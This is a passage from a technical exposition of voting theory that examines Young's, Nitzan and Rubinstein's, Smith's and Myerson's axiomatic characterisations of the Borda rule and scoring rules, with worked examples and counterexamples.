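For the ballots abc, bca and cab, with x = a, the only other copy is acb, cba and bac, obtained by exchanging b and c. Together the two copies contain all six ballots. The argument also works for the cycle that leaves out d, so there is no need to find suitable cycles through all four alternatives.

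Nagahisa stays closer to Young, but considers the original proof hard to follow because Young does not explain clearly how votes, vectors and graphs are connected, and because most economists do not know the graph theorem. Nagahisa's reconstruction replaces the theorem with a count of dimensions. There are m(m−1)/2 margins, and the possible Borda parts form a space of dimension m − 1. Every cycle through all the alternatives is orthogonal to that space. Nagahisa concludes that the cycles span the whole orthogonal complement, but orthogonality shows only that they lie within it. Proving that they span it requires a construction like the one for four alternatives, though the amplification argument makes this step unnecessary.

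### No axiom is redundant

Young did not discuss whether the four axioms are independent. They are, since for each axiom some rule violates it and satisfies the other three. The following rules show this for three alternatives.

| Choice rule | Neutral | Consistent | Faithful | Cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | yes | yes | yes | **no** |
| Copeland's rule | yes | **no** | yes | yes |
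| Lowest Borda total | yes | yes | **no** | yes |
| Weighted Borda totals | **no** | yes | yes | yes |

Copeland's rule elects the alternatives with the most pairwise wins minus pairwise losses. In the five-voter example it elects a, which beats both rivals. Suppose six more voters join, two each with acb, cba and bac. Their votes form a pure cycle, so Copeland's rule applied to them alone ties all three alternatives. Consistency would then require all eleven voters together to elect a. But the new cycle offsets enough of the cyclic part of the original margins for b to beat a by one vote. Since b also beats c by three, Copeland's rule elects b. Nagahisa gives a cruder example, a rule that elects a single voter's favourite but declares a complete tie for any larger group.

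The weighted rule comes from Nitzan and Rubinstein, who multiply each alternative's sum of margins by its own weight, for example 1 for a, 2 for b and 3 for c. The rule is consistent because the weighted sums still add up across groups, and it satisfies cancellation because a sum of zero remains zero after weighting. On a single ballot the sums are 2, 0 and −2 from top to bottom, so only the favourite has a positive score, whatever the weights. Neutrality fails on the ballots abc and bac, where a and b each have a sum of 2, but their weighted scores are 2 and 4, so b wins alone.

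This example has to be changed for four alternatives. The sums on one ballot are then 3, 1, −1 and −3, so a second-placed alternative with weight 4 beats a favourite with weight 1. Nitzan and Rubinstein's theorem is unaffected, because it uses a monotonicity condition in place of faithfulness. For choice rules, one can bring the weights closer together or use Nagahisa's alternative, which is the Borda rule with a fixed order to break ties, except when all alternatives are tied.

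Young's theorem also requires the voting rule to be defined for electorates of every size. Heckelman and Ragan (2021), in *Symmetric Scoring Rules and a New Characterization of the Borda Count*, remark that readers often overlook this. If a society always has exactly five members, consistency and faithfulness place no constraint on its voting rule, and Copeland's rule satisfies the remaining axioms. Nagahisa regrets that Young's result therefore cannot be compared with Arrow's theorem. Characterisations for a fixed electorate exist, but they need other axioms. Mihara (2017), in *Characterizing the Borda ranking rule for a fixed population*, uses the condition that offsetting changes in the relative positions of two alternatives do not alter their social order.

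### Does cancellation assume too much?

Terzopoulou and Endriss, in *The Borda Class*, call cancellation the most critical of the four axioms for identifying the Borda rule. It is also the easiest to attack. A neutral and consistent rule satisfies cancellation exactly when its outcome depends only on the pairwise margins. Cancellation and consistency together imply this dependence. Conversely, if a neutral rule depends only on margins and all margins are zero, renaming the alternatives changes nothing, so they must all tie, as cancellation requires. An advocate of plurality, who thinks first places have special importance, has no reason to accept that only pairwise comparisons count.

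Cancellation is stronger than the example of two opposite ballots suggests. Suppose four voters have the ballots abcd, dcab, cbad and dbac. No two of these ballots are opposites, but every margin is zero, so cancellation requires a four-way tie. A scoring rule with 5, 3, 2 and 0 points ties all four alternatives whenever two voters have opposite ballots, since 5 + 0 = 3 + 2. But on these four ballots it gives a 11 points, b 9, and c and d 10 each. Someone who accepts only that opposite ballots offset each other can therefore still reject the Borda rule when there are four alternatives.

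Nagahisa doubts that cancellation is reasonable even for opposite ballots. Suppose two voters rank ten alternatives in opposite orders. Cancellation requires all ten to tie, but an alternative near the middle of both rankings looks like a fair compromise, while each voter's first choice is the other's last. A scoring rule can favour the compromise by giving the middle places more points than the average of the first and last. Nagahisa also objects that an axiom should not be too close to the rule it is meant to support, and that cancellation comes close to prescribing the Borda result in a special case.

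One reply is that using only margins does not by itself favour Borda. Copeland's rule and maximin also use only margins, and they always elect a Condorcet winner if there is one. Condorcet's followers consider pairwise comparisons decisive. Consistency leads from this information to Borda's rule instead of theirs, so cancellation does not already contain the whole conclusion.

Another reply is to derive the Borda rule from a condition that does not mention pairwise counts. *Balancedness*, the subject of *Balancedness of Social Choice Correspondences* (2018), requires that if one voter ranks x immediately above y, another ranks y immediately above x, and both swap the two alternatives, the result stays the same. Under a scoring rule, x then loses the difference in score between two neighbouring places on one ballot and gains such a difference on the other. If the result is never to change,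 these differences must be equal wherever they occur, and the only scoring rules with equal differences are the Borda rule, its reverse and the complete tie.

This does not remove the assumption, since such an exchange leaves every margin unchanged, and a rule based on margins therefore satisfies balancedness automatically. But it makes the disagreement easier to judge, because the question becomes whether moving up one place should count the same everywhere on a ballot. Plurality counts only the step into first place. Someone who prefers the compromise in Nagahisa's example has to hold that a step near the bottom of a ranking matters more than a step near the top.

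## Nitzan and Rubinstein's characterisation of the Borda ranking

Young's theorem concerns the winners and leaves the order of the losers open. In 1981 Nitzan and Rubinstein proved a theorem about the whole order: the Borda ranking is the only ranking rule that satisfies neutrality, monotonicity, consistency and cancellation. Consistency here is the pairwise form, which applies whenever two groups agree about a and b, even if they disagree about every other pair. (In 2025 Nitzan and Barokas studied a weaker condition, which applies only when the groups agree on the whole ranking.)

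The theorem differs from Young's in three ways. First, each voter prefers one alternative in every pair, but these preferences need not be transitive, so a voter may prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. Second, the rule returns a ranking, possibly with ties, instead of a choice set. Third, monotonicity replaces faithfulness. Nitzan and Rubinstein call the change from choice sets to rankings insignificant because they could obtain the same result for choice sets. Allowing intransitive preferences matters more because the proof uses them.

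Later papers sometimes describe the theorem differently. Goto and Nakada credit Nitzan and Rubinstein with the ranking version of Young's theorem, but state it for strict ballots and with faithfulness, meaning that a single voter's ranking becomes the social ranking, though the 1981 paper assumes neither. Skowron and colleagues do mention the intransitive voters. Chebotarev and Shamis include monotonicity among the theorem's axioms, and credit Debord and Marchant with versions that use faithfulness. The version with strict ballots and faithfulness is also true, and can be proved with a small change to the proof below.

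### What monotonicity requires

Suppose that society ranks alternative a at least as high as alternative b. One voter who preferred a third alternative, c, to a now prefers a to c, and all other comparisons stay the same. The axiom then requires society to rank a strictly above b.

A single changed comparison is therefore enough to break a tie, which is why Chebotarev and Shamis class the axiom as strong monotonicity. The theorem depends on this tie-breaking. If the axiom only preserved a lead that alternative a already had, the rule that always ties everything would satisfy it, because no alternative ever leads under that rule, and would also satisfy the other three axioms.

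The axiom does not directly restrict how a ranks against c, the alternative it has overtaken on one ballot. With only two alternatives there is no c, so every rule satisfies the axiom, and both the rule that always declares a tie and the rule that follows the minority satisfy all four conditions. Nitzan and Rubinstein assume only that the set of alternatives is finite, but their theorem needs at least three.

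Monotonicity suits intransitive voters better than faithfulness does. A voter who prefers a to b, b to c and c to a has no favourite for society to adopt, as faithfulness requires. Monotonicity applies to fewer changes when ballots must be strict orders. A voter with the ballot cba, for example, cannot come to prefer a to c and keep the other two comparisons, because that would create a cycle. If cycles are allowed, any comparison can change on its own.

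### Voters as rounds of a tournament

Nitzan and Rubinstein point out that their model also describes a tournament with several rounds. The alternatives are players, and each voter is a round in which every player meets every other player once, without draws. If voter i prefers a to b, then a beats b in round i. Results within a round are often not transitive, so it is natural here not to require voters' preferences to be transitive.

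Since Borda gives an alternative one point for each alternative below it on a ballot, the Borda total is the number of matches won, and this definition still works when a round has no order. Take two rounds with three players:

| | a against b | b against c | c against a | Wins for a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | a wins | b wins | c wins | 1, 1, 1 |
| Round 2 | b wins | b wins | a wins | 1, 2, 0 |
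| Both rounds | 1–1 | b leads 2–0 | 1–1 | 2, 3, 1 |

The Borda ranking is b, a, c. Players a and b have each beaten the other once, but b ranks higher because it beat c twice. Nitzan and Rubinstein contrast this with Arrow's approach, in which the social ranking of two alternatives depends on how they do against each other.

The axioms lead to the same ranking. Round 1 is a pure cycle, so neutrality makes it a complete tie. By consistency, the ranking for both rounds combined is then the ranking for round 2.

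That ranking follows from the opposite circle, in which b beats a, a beats c and c beats b. This is also a complete tie. Changing the result between b and c so that b wins produces round 2. Because b was tied with a and has gained a win over a third player, b now ranks strictly above a by monotonicity. Player a must also rank strictly above c. If c ranked at least as high as a in round 2, then giving c the win over b would put c strictly above a in the circle, but all three are tied there.

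For three players, neutrality and monotonicity thus settle every single round. Larger tournaments need another condition, which Rubinstein had supplied a year earlier in *Ranking the Participants in a Tournament* (1980). That paper considers one tournament, in which each pair meets once, and characterises the ranking by number of wins. Abdelmeged, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Theory of Side-Choosing Games to Create and Disseminate Knowledge*, summarise its three axioms:

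- The names of the players do not affect the ranking.
- A player who turns a loss into a win moves ahead of everyone who was level with that player.
- The relative ranking of two players does not depend on matches in which neither takes part.

The last axiom, independence of irrelevant matches, is weaker than Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which only the match between two players could affect their relative ranking. With three players it imposes no restriction, because every match involves at least one of any two players.

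### From one voter to a group

Nitzan and Rubinstein derive independence, which Rubinstein had to assume in 1980. They can do this because their rule covers any number of rounds and they can add one round to the reverse of another. Their proof has the following steps, where −P is the profile P with every comparison reversed.

1. Reversing all comparisons reverses the ranking. Suppose that a ranks strictly above b in P and at least as high as b in −P. By consistency, a ranks strictly above b in P + (−P). But every margin in that profile is zero, so cancellation requires a tie.
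2. Only the margins matter, as in Young's proof. If P and Q had the same margins, but c ranked strictly above d in P and not in Q, step 1 and consistency would put c strictly above d in P + (−Q), where all margins are zero.
3. When there is one voter, comparisons that involve neither a nor b do not affect how a and b rank. Take two voters who differ only about c and d, and suppose that a ranks strictly above b for the first voter and not for the second. Combine the first voter with the reverse of the second. By consistency, a ranks strictly above b. But the only margin left is the one between c and d, so exchanging the names a and b changes nothing, and neutrality requires the two to tie.
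4. When there is one voter, the alternatives rank by their number of wins. This follows from Rubinstein's theorem, since step 3 is independence of irrelevant matches.
5. If every voter gives a at least as many wins as b, then the group ranks a at least as high as b, by consistency. If some voter gives a more wins, the group ranks a strictly higher.

In most groups, though, some voters give a more wins and others give b more. Nitzan and Rubinstein handle these cases by redistributing the comparisons among the voters. For every pair x and y, they keep the number of voters who prefer x to y the same, so by step 2 the ranking does not change. If a has at least as many wins as b in total, they aim for a redistribution in which every voter gives a at least as many wins as b.

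### Where intransitive voters help

Suppose that two voters cast the ballots acb and bac. In total a has three wins and b has two, but the second voter gives b two wins and a only one. If the two voters exchange their comparisons of b and c, the first voter's ballot becomes abc, which gives a two wins and b one. The second voter now prefers b to a, a to c and c to b, so each alternative has one win. Both voters now give a at least as many wins as b, and step 5 applies.

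The second voter still prefers b to a, which on a strict ballot would give b more wins than a. The rearrangement has to preserve the two voters' disagreement about a and b, so one of them must always prefer b. The rearrangement therefore cannot be done with two strict ballots.

Such a rearrangement does not always exist, although Nitzan and Rubinstein write that one can "easily construct" it. In the ballots cab, cab and cba, for example, a has two wins in total and b has one. All three voters prefer c to both a and b, so exchanging those comparisons changes nothing. In any rearrangement, the voter who prefers b to a still gives b one win and a none.

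The theorem still gives the right answer here. Together, the ballots cab and cba produce a tie between a and b, because swapping a and b leaves the same two ballots. The remaining cab voter ranks a above b, so by consistency the group does too.

Groups that tie a and b also repair the proof in general. We first double any given profile so that all margins are even. For each third alternative z, we then add voters whose only nonzero margins form a cycle among a, b and z. Renaming the three in turn leaves these margins unchanged, so the added voters tie a and b and cannot affect how the two compare. We choose the size and direction of each cycle so that a and b end up with the same margin over z.

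After this has been done for every z, a and b differ only in their margin against each other. That margin is half the difference between their sums of margins, since a circle leaves the sums unchanged. There are two cases:

- If the sums are equal, a and b are interchangeable, and neutrality ties them.
- If a has the larger sum, the verdict on a and b is the same in every such profile. After enough copying, any two of these profiles have the same margin of a over b, and they differ only by margins in which a and b are interchangeable.

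One example then determines the ranking in the second case. When two voters make opposite comparisons, all the alternatives tie. If the voter who prefers c to a reverses that comparison, a must rank strictly above b by monotonicity. The sums of margins are now 2 for a and 0 for b, so a larger sum always means a higher rank.

This argument does not need intransitive voters, because groups of strict ballots can produce any even margins. With strict ballots and faithfulness, a single voter who ranks a above b determines the verdict instead, which proves the version Goto and Nakada state. The pairwise form of consistency makes circles easier to handle than in Young's proof. Young had to show that a circle among three of four alternatives leaves the fourth tied with the others, but here it is enough to show that a and b tie.

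### Why each axiom is needed

For each axiom, Nitzan and Rubinstein give a rule that violates only that axiom. For neutrality, they use the weighted Borda rule described earlier. This rule is monotonic because gaining a win still raises an alternative's score without affecting the score of any third alternative.

Nitzan and Rubinstein's example of a rule that violates consistency ranks alternatives by how many rivals each beats or ties in majority comparisons, and uses Borda totals to separate alternatives with equal counts. Without the Borda totals, the rule would also violate monotonicity, because extra support for one of two tied alternatives could not break the tie if it left every majority result unchanged. With the five voters from Young's proof, three with the ballot abc and two with bca, a beats both rivals and comes first. Suppose a sixth voter prefers b to a, a to c and c to b.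 Alone, this voter produces a complete tie, so consistency requires the ranking to stay the same when they join the other five. But a and b now tie at three votes each, and both still beat c. Their counts are equal, and b moves ahead with 8 Borda points to 7.

Cancellation is needed, as shown by a rule that squares the number of alternatives each voter ranks below a given alternative, then adds the squares to get that alternative's score. The rule is neutral, consistent and monotonic, but it favours alternatives that some voters rank very high and others rank low. On the opposite ballots abc and cba, a and c each score 4 and b scores 2, whereas cancellation requires all three to tie.

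The reverse of the Borda ranking fails only monotonicity. As in Young's theorem, the other three axioms leave only the Borda rule, its reverse and the complete tie, so monotonicity is needed only to select the Borda rule from these three. Bubboloni and Gori (2022), in *A generalization to networks of Young's characterization of the Borda rule*, prove the same for choice sets in a much wider setting. A rule that satisfies the other three axioms must be the Borda rule if it elects the Borda winners in at least one profile where these are neither the alternatives with the lowest score nor the whole set.

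Their result also covers competitions in which some pairs of teams meet more often than others, but the score must then be wins minus losses. Suppose that a and b meet twenty times and win ten matches each, while c plays each of them twice and wins one match against each. Counting only wins would rank c last, with two wins against eleven each for a and b. But every team has won half its matches against each of the others, so cancellation requires a three-way tie. Wins minus losses gives this tie because it is zero for all three.

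## Why consistency forces a rule to count points

Without cancellation, the other scoring rules are allowed again. Young proved in 1975 that an anonymous and neutral choice rule is consistent if and only if it is a scoring rule, simple or composite. The ones that are also continuous are exactly the simple scoring rules.

A simple scoring rule uses one list of scores, and a composite one uses further lists to break ties. Brandt and colleagues give the example of a rule that elects the plurality winner and breaks ties by Borda total.

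Smith had proved the corresponding theorem for rankings in 1973. Young (1974), in *A Note on Preference Aggregation*, gave a different proof of it in four pages, relying on lemmas from the longer paper that appeared a year later. The theorems of 1973 and 1975 run parallel, under different names:

| | 1973 theorem | 1975 theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a vote | one ranking, with ties allowed | a set of winners |
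| Name for consistency | separability | consistency |
| Name for continuity | Archimedean property | continuity |
| Rules without continuity | generalised point systems | simple and composite scoring rules |
| Rules with continuity | point systems | simple scoring rules |

*Voting with Partial Orders* (2024) credits both authors with the same result, but the two theorems start from different information. Smith's axiom also constrains the order of the losers, whereas a choice rule need not rank them at all. This makes it less obvious that a choice rule must choose by counting points.

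### Ties broken by a second count

Suppose a rule elects the alternative with the most first places and breaks ties by the number of second places. Two voters cast the ballots acb and cba. Alternatives a and c have one first place each, but c wins because it also has a second place and a has none.

With k copies of this pair and one added voter whose ballot is acb, alternative a has k + 1 first places and c has k, so a wins however large k is. Although the pair elects only c, no number of copies can outvote the added voter. Young used this example to show what continuity excludes. Continuity requires that if a group has a single winner, enough copies of that group will prevail over any other group. Every simple scoring rule satisfies this condition, because a single winner leads in points, and copying the group multiplies that lead while the other group's points stay the same.

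Myerson (1995), in *Axiomatic derivation of scoring rules without the ordering assumption*, calls the condition "overwhelming majority" to convey its motivation. As one group is copied more and more times, the other becomes a vanishing share of the electorate and should not overturn the larger group's decision. Myerson still lets the smaller group choose among winners whom the larger group has left tied. Under plurality, for example, one extra voter can break a tie between two candidates with a million votes each.

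Formula One uses a composite rule, separating drivers who are level on points by their wins, then by their second places, and so on. When the number of voters is limited, a simple scoring rule can give the same results as a composite one. With at most n voters, for example, plurality with ties broken by second places is equivalent to scores of 1, 1/(n+1) and 0, because all the second places together add up to less than one first place. The two kinds of rule differ only when one rule has to cover electorates of every size, since no positive score for second place is small enough for all of them.

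Smith's solution was to allow infinitesimal points, which are positive but smaller than every positive real number. Warren D. Smith (2005), in *The voting impossibilities of Arrow, Gibbard & Satterthwaite, and Young*, notes that one can equally well treat each score as a list of real numbers and compare totals as a dictionary orders words, by the first entry and then the next. (This is a different Smith from the author of the 1973 theorem.)

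### Negative and fractional voters

The earlier sections showed that scoring rules are consistent. It is harder to start with a consistent rule and find its scores. Anonymity lets us represent a profile as a vector of m! whole numbers, which count the voters who cast each possible ballot. The first step is to extend the rule to vectors that contain other numbers.

Let e be the profile with one voter for each possible ballot. Renaming the alternatives leaves e unchanged, so a neutral rule ties all the alternatives on e. If the rule is also consistent, adding e to a profile never changes the result. This lets us define results for profiles with negative counts. With three alternatives, for example, adding e to "minus one voter with the ballot abc" leaves five voters, one for each of the other ballots, and we give the negative voter the same result as those five.

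Fractions work in a similar way. Since copying a profile does not change its result, a profile with half a voter on one ballot and a third of a voter on another gets the result of the profile six times as large. Merlin shows that each extension is unique. Consistency and neutrality still hold for the new profiles. We can now subtract groups as well as add them, and any two profiles have further profiles between them.

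### Three alternatives on squared paper

For rankings, the rest of the proof compares two alternatives at a time. With three alternatives it fits on a sheet of squared paper.

To compare a and b, subtract the number of first places that b has from the number that a has, and plot the difference to the right. Do the same for second places and plot the difference upwards. Third places need no axis, because the three differences always add up to zero. Each ballot is then a step on the paper:

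| Ballot | Right | Up |
|---|---|---|
| acb | 1 | 0 |
| abc | 1 | −1 |
| cab | 0 | 1 |
| bca | −1 | 0 |
| bac | −1 | 1 |
| cba | 0 | −1 |

A group's point is the sum of its voters' steps. In the town of eleven voters, East is at (5, −2) and West at (−4, −2), so the whole town is at (1, −4).

Many profiles share the same point, so we first have to show that the point alone determines how a and b compare. Two profiles with the same point differ by a profile at the origin. Merlin shows that every profile at the origin is a combination of four small groups, where the multiples may be negative or fractional:

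- cab and cba;
- acb and bca;
- abc, bca and cab;
- acb, bac and cba.

Swapping the names a and b leaves each of the first two groups unchanged, and renaming all three alternatives in a circle leaves each of the last two unchanged. By neutrality, a and b therefore tie in each group. By consistency, they also tie in any combination of these groups, and adding such a combination to a profile does not change how a and b compare.

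We colour a point red if the rule ranks a above b there, and blue if it ranks b above a. Unless the rule ties everything, there are points of both colours. If two points are red, every point between them is also red, because it represents a mixture of two groups for which the rule ranks a above b. The blue points have the same property. Swapping the names a and b reflects each point through the origin, so the blue region is the reflection of the red region.

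Any points where a and b tie have no colour, but these cannot fill an area. Mixing a tied group with a red one gives a red point, however small the red group's share, so every tied point has red points arbitrarily close to it. This leaves two regions without dents, each a copy of the other after a half-turn about the origin, and no area outside them. They must be the two sides of a straight line through the origin.

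For some numbers q and r, a point is on the red side of the line when q times its distance to the right plus r times its distance upwards is positive. If first place earns q points, second place r and third place 0, this sum is a's total minus b's total. By neutrality, the same scores apply to every other pair, so the rule ranks alternatives by points.

The slope of the line depends on the scoring rule. Under plurality, r is 0 and the line is vertical, running through cab and cba. The line turns as r rises, and under antiplurality, where r equals q, it runs through abc and bac. The Borda line, where r is half of q, passes midway between cba and abc. The town's point, (1, −4), is on a's side as long as r is less than a quarter of q. This agrees with the earlier calculation that b overtakes a when a second place is worth a quarter of a first place.

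On the line, a and b have equal totals. Either the rule ties them everywhere on the line, or the origin divides the line into a red half and a blue half and a second list of scores settles the comparison. The second case occurs in Young's example if we plot a against c instead of a against b. The pair acb and cba is at (0, −1), on the vertical plurality line. Copying the pair only moves the point further down the line, but adding a voter with the ballot acb moves it one step to the right, onto a's side. Continuity rules out a line with two colours, so only simple scoring rules remain.

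With m alternatives, the sheet of paper becomes a space of m − 1 dimensions, and the line becomes a hyperplane. A hyperplane is a flat boundary with one dimension fewer than the space around it, such as a plane in ordinary space. If the rule does not tie a and b everywhere on the hyperplane, the same argument applies within it and yields another list of scores. Each repetition lowers the dimension by one, so a composite rule never needs more than m − 1 lists.

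Smith's 1973 proof used least upper bounds and bases of vector spaces. In Merlin's view, Young's emphasis on convexity (the absence of dents) was new and anticipated the geometry of voting that Donald Saari developed from the mid-1980s.

### From rankings to sets of winners

When a choice rule elects c, we cannot tell how a compares with b, so colouring pairs no longer works. Instead, we consider the profiles in which a is one of the winners. These form a region in the m!-dimensional space of all counts.

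If a wins in two profiles, a also wins in their sum, by consistency, and in any positive multiple of either. The region where a wins is therefore a convex cone, meaning that it consists of rays from the origin and contains every point between any two of its points. Instant runoff is anonymous, neutral and unaffected by copying, but its region for a is not convex. In the example with 26 voters, both groups of 13 elect a, but b wins in the profile midway between them, which is half of their union.

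Next we need a boundary between the region of a and the region of b. The rule that always ties every alternative is the scoring rule with all scores equal. Any other rule elects a alone in some profile. Myerson proves this by taking a profile with the smallest possible choice set. Suppose that this set contains both a and b but not c. If a and c exchange places in a copy of the profile, the winners are the same except that c replaces a. Both profiles elect b, so by consistency their sum elects the original winners without a. No choice set can be smaller than the smallest, so the smallest must have only one member. Renaming the alternatives then gives such a profile for each of them.

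Suppose several groups each elect a alone, and several others each elect b alone. By consistency, the first groups combined elect a alone and the others combined elect b alone, so the two combined electorates cannot have identical ballots. Geometrically, no mixture of profiles that elect a alone equals a mixture of profiles that elect b alone. By a standard theorem, a hyperplane through the origin then separates the two kinds of profile.

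The hyperplane gives each kind of ballot a weight. If we multiply the number of ballots of each kind by its weight and add up the results, the sum is never negative when a wins alone and never positive when b wins alone. The same holds when a or b is one of several winners. If a is one of several winners in a profile, then any number of copies of that profile, combined with one group that elects a alone, also elects a alone. If the profile's sum were negative, enough copies would make the combined sum negative, which is impossible when a wins alone.

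(There is one technical difficulty. The counts are fractions, but the slope of a boundary can be irrational, as when second place is worth 1/√2 of a first place. Young proved two lemmas to carry the argument from fractions to all real numbers.)

### How the weights become scores

For three alternatives there are six weights. Neutrality reduces them to three. If we swap the names a and b in a list of weights and change all the signs, the new list also separates the two regions, and so does the average of the two lists. In the average, ballots that differ only by a swap of a and b have opposite weights:

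| Ballot | Weight | Ballot with a and b swapped | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc | p | bac | −p |
| acb | q | bca | −q |
| cab | r | cba | −r |

The ballots abc, bca and cab produce a three-way tie. Because a is among the winners, the ballots' weights sum to at least zero, and because b is also among the winners, they sum to at most zero. The sum p − q + r is therefore zero, so p = q − r.

Let first place be worth q points, second place r and third place nothing. On the ballot acb, a gets q more points than b, which is that ballot's weight. On cab the difference is r, and on abc it is q − r, which equals p. Every ballot's weight is therefore a's points minus b's points, and the weighted sum for a profile is a's total minus b's. If a wins, it has at least as many points as b. Neutrality gives the same scores for all other pairs, so a winner always has the highest total.

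With more alternatives there are more weights, and we need a table of how often each alternative holds each rank. Warren Smith describes the proof as moving to fewer and fewer dimensions. With four alternatives, a profile has 24 counts, its table has 16 entries, and the rule finally compares four totals.

A consistent rule depends only on the table. To show this, take a profile in which every alternative holds every rank equally often, and let w be one of its winners. As in the amplification argument from the section on the Borda rule, we add copies of the profile that permute the other alternatives while w stays fixed. In the sum, w holds each rank equally often, and for each of those ranks all orders of the others are equally common. The sum is therefore a multiple of e, so all alternatives tie. As before, this means that they all win in the original profile too.

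If two profiles have the same table, their difference has a table of zeros, so all the alternatives tie on it. Adding this difference to one profile gives the other without changing the result. The rule therefore gives the same result for the cycle abc, bca, cab as for the opposite cycle acb, bac, cba, because each alternative is first, second and third once in both. A method based on majority comparisons can distinguish the two cycles. For three alternatives, the difference between these cycles is the only information missing from the table.

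The total weight of a profile must also depend only on its table, since the total is zero whenever the table is all zeros. The weight of a ballot is therefore a sum of contributions, one for each alternative at its rank. If we average over all renamings of the alternatives other than a and b, each of these alternatives contributes the same amount at a given rank. They fill the ranks that a and b leave free, so their combined contribution depends only on the ranks of a and b. Each weight is then a number for a's rank plus a number for b's rank. Swapping a and b changes the weight's sign, so the numbers for b are the negatives of those for a, and the weight is again a's score minus b's score.

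(The averaging cannot reduce all the weights to zero. The regions of the m alternatives are copies of one another and together fill the space, so each of them has an interior, where every separating list gives a sum that is not zero.)

Skowron and colleagues use the same method for committees. They extend the rule to fractional and negative counts, show that the profiles on which two committees are equally good form a hyperplane, and read the scores from its coefficients.

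### Alternatives that share the highest total

So far we know that all winners have the highest total. If only one alternative has it, that alternative wins. If several have it, continuity ensures that all of them win.

Suppose that a and b share the highest total in some profile, but the rule elects only b. Take another group in which a has more points than anyone else. Add this group to any number of copies of the profile, and a alone has the highest total, so a is the only winner. But continuity requires b to be the only winner when there are enough copies, which is a contradiction.

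If the rule elects other alternatives along with b, but not a, we first remove them from the set of winners. For each of them, we add a copy of the profile in which a and that alternative have swapped places. Only b wins in every one of these profiles, including the original, so by consistency b alone wins in their sum. Since a still shares the highest total there, the previous argument applies.

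Without continuity, the rule may elect only some of the alternatives with the highest total. Repeating the argument on profiles where all totals are equal gives a second list of scores. For choice rules, but not for rankings, one must also check that a tie between two alternatives ahead of a third follows the same second list as a tie among all three. One can check this by adding groups of voters that treat the two leaders alike, which turns one kind of tie into the other.

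Continuity therefore restricts the choice of rule much less than consistency does. Without continuity, a rule must still count points, but it can then break ties by counting further points. It cannot break ties alphabetically, because that would violate neutrality.

### Equal gaps from four voters

The theorem offers a second route to the Borda rule. We already know that the rule counts points, so we only have to find out which scores satisfy cancellation. Consider four voters with the ballots abc, cab, cba and bac. In each pair of alternatives, two voters prefer one and two prefer the other, so all margins are zero and cancellation requires a three-way tie. The totals are

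- s1 + 2·s2 + s3 for a,
- s1 + 2·s2 + s3 for b,
- 2·s1 + 2·s3 for c.

They are equal only if s1 + 2·s2 + s3 = 2·s1 + 2·s3. This simplifies to 2·s2 = s1 + s3, or s1 − s2 = s2 − s3, so the two gaps are equal.

The opposite ballots abc and cba were enough for three alternatives, but an example with four voters works for any number of alternatives. In the exchange from the discussion of balancedness, one voter ranks a immediately above b, another ranks b immediately above a, and both swap the two, which leaves every margin unchanged. Adding the reverses of the two swapped ballots to the two original ballots gives a group of four with zero margins. The two swapped ballots and their reverses form another such group. Cancellation ties all alternatives in both groups.

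Any third alternative has the same total in both groups because its places have not changed. All alternatives are tied within each group, so a must also have the same total in both. The gap that a loses on one ballot therefore equals the gap it gains on the other. In the example with abc, cab, cba and bac, the original ballots are abc and cba, and the reversed ones are cab and bac.

This proof does not need continuity. If a composite rule ties all the candidates, their totals must be equal under each of its lists of points, so cancellation forces every list to have equal gaps between successive scores. A further list with equal gaps cannot break a Borda tie, because it ranks candidates by their Borda totals or by the reverse. This leaves the same three rules as in the 1974 proof, and faithfulness again selects the Borda rule. Unlike the 1974 proof, this one must assume anonymity in order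 to turn profiles into vectors.

### The direction and size of the scores

Consistency does not require higher places to score more points. On the squared paper, the line may have any slope, and either side of it may belong to a. Smith's monotonicity condition ensures that the ballots acb, abc and cab, which rank a above b, are not on b's side of the line. If second place were worth more than first, for example, abc would be on b's side.

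The axioms give no reason to prefer one set of scores to another. Plurality and the Borda rule are both anonymous, neutral, consistent and continuous, so a supporter of either can cite Young's theorem against instant runoff but not against the other rule. An argument for particular scores needs a further condition, such as cancellation for the Borda rule.

*Optimal Voting* (2026) looks for the rule that gives the highest expected welfare when only the voters' rankings are known. The expected welfare from an alternative is a sum with one term for each voter, and Young's theorem then shows that the rule that maximises it is a scoring rule. Under the paper's assumptions, some scoring rule is therefore optimal on average as the electorate grows. This holds for a family of welfare measures, and the best scores can differ between measures.

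The best scores also depend on how much voters typically gain from each rank. Suppose welfare is the sum of utilities, and a voter's utilities for three alternatives are independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The voter's favourite is then worth 3/4 on average, the second choice 1/2 and the last choice 1/4. The gaps are equal, so the best scores are Borda's. If the utilities instead follow an exponential distribution, in which small values are common and large ones rare, the gap between first and second place is on average twice the gap between second and third. The best scores are then 3, 1 and 0, which are closer to plurality.

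## Consistency with other ballots and other accompanying axioms

Young's 1975 theorem assumes that a ballot is a ranking and combines consistency with anonymity, neutrality and continuity. In 1995 Myerson kept these axioms, dropped the assumption about ballots, and still arrived at scoring rules.

### Any finite set of votes

In Myerson's set-up, voters choose from a finite list of permitted votes, which can be rankings, sets of names or cards of different colours. Anonymity is built in, because the outcome depends only on how many voters cast each vote. Neutrality has to be reworded, since a vote need not mention the alternatives. It then requires that, for every renaming of the alternatives, some way of exchanging the votes for one another renames the winners to match.

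A scoring rule now gives each alternative x a fixed number of points S_x(v) for every vote v and elects the alternatives with the highest total. Myerson proves that every consistent, continuous and neutral rule is a scoring rule.

This setting admits approval voting, which Young's setting excludes. In approval voting, voters name as many alternatives as they like, and each named alternative gets one point. In Myerson's example, two voters both rank a first, b second and c third, but one has utilities of 1, 0.1 and 0 for them and the other has 1, 0.9 and 0. If a single vote is equally likely to decide the race between any pair of alternatives, the first voter does best to approve only a, and the second to approve a and b. Because their rankings are the same, a rule that uses only rankings treats them identically.

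Myerson also connects consistency with strategy. Suppose a group changes its votes while everyone else's stay the same, and the winner changes from a to b. It would be awkward for the group if the same change could replace b with a when other people vote differently. Myerson's nonreversal axiom rules this out, except when a and b both win before and after the change in both situations. Consistency implies nonreversal, and the converse holds if all alternatives tie when nobody votes.

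Suppose a wins in two separate groups P and Q, and b wins in their union. Suppose also that the members of P first abstain and then vote. If Q votes too, a wins before P votes and b wins after. If nobody else votes, everything ties before P votes, so b is among the winners, and a is among the winners after. By nonreversal, a and b must both win in all four cases. So a wins in the union and b wins in both groups, as consistency requires.

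### Approval voting and two disjoint ballots

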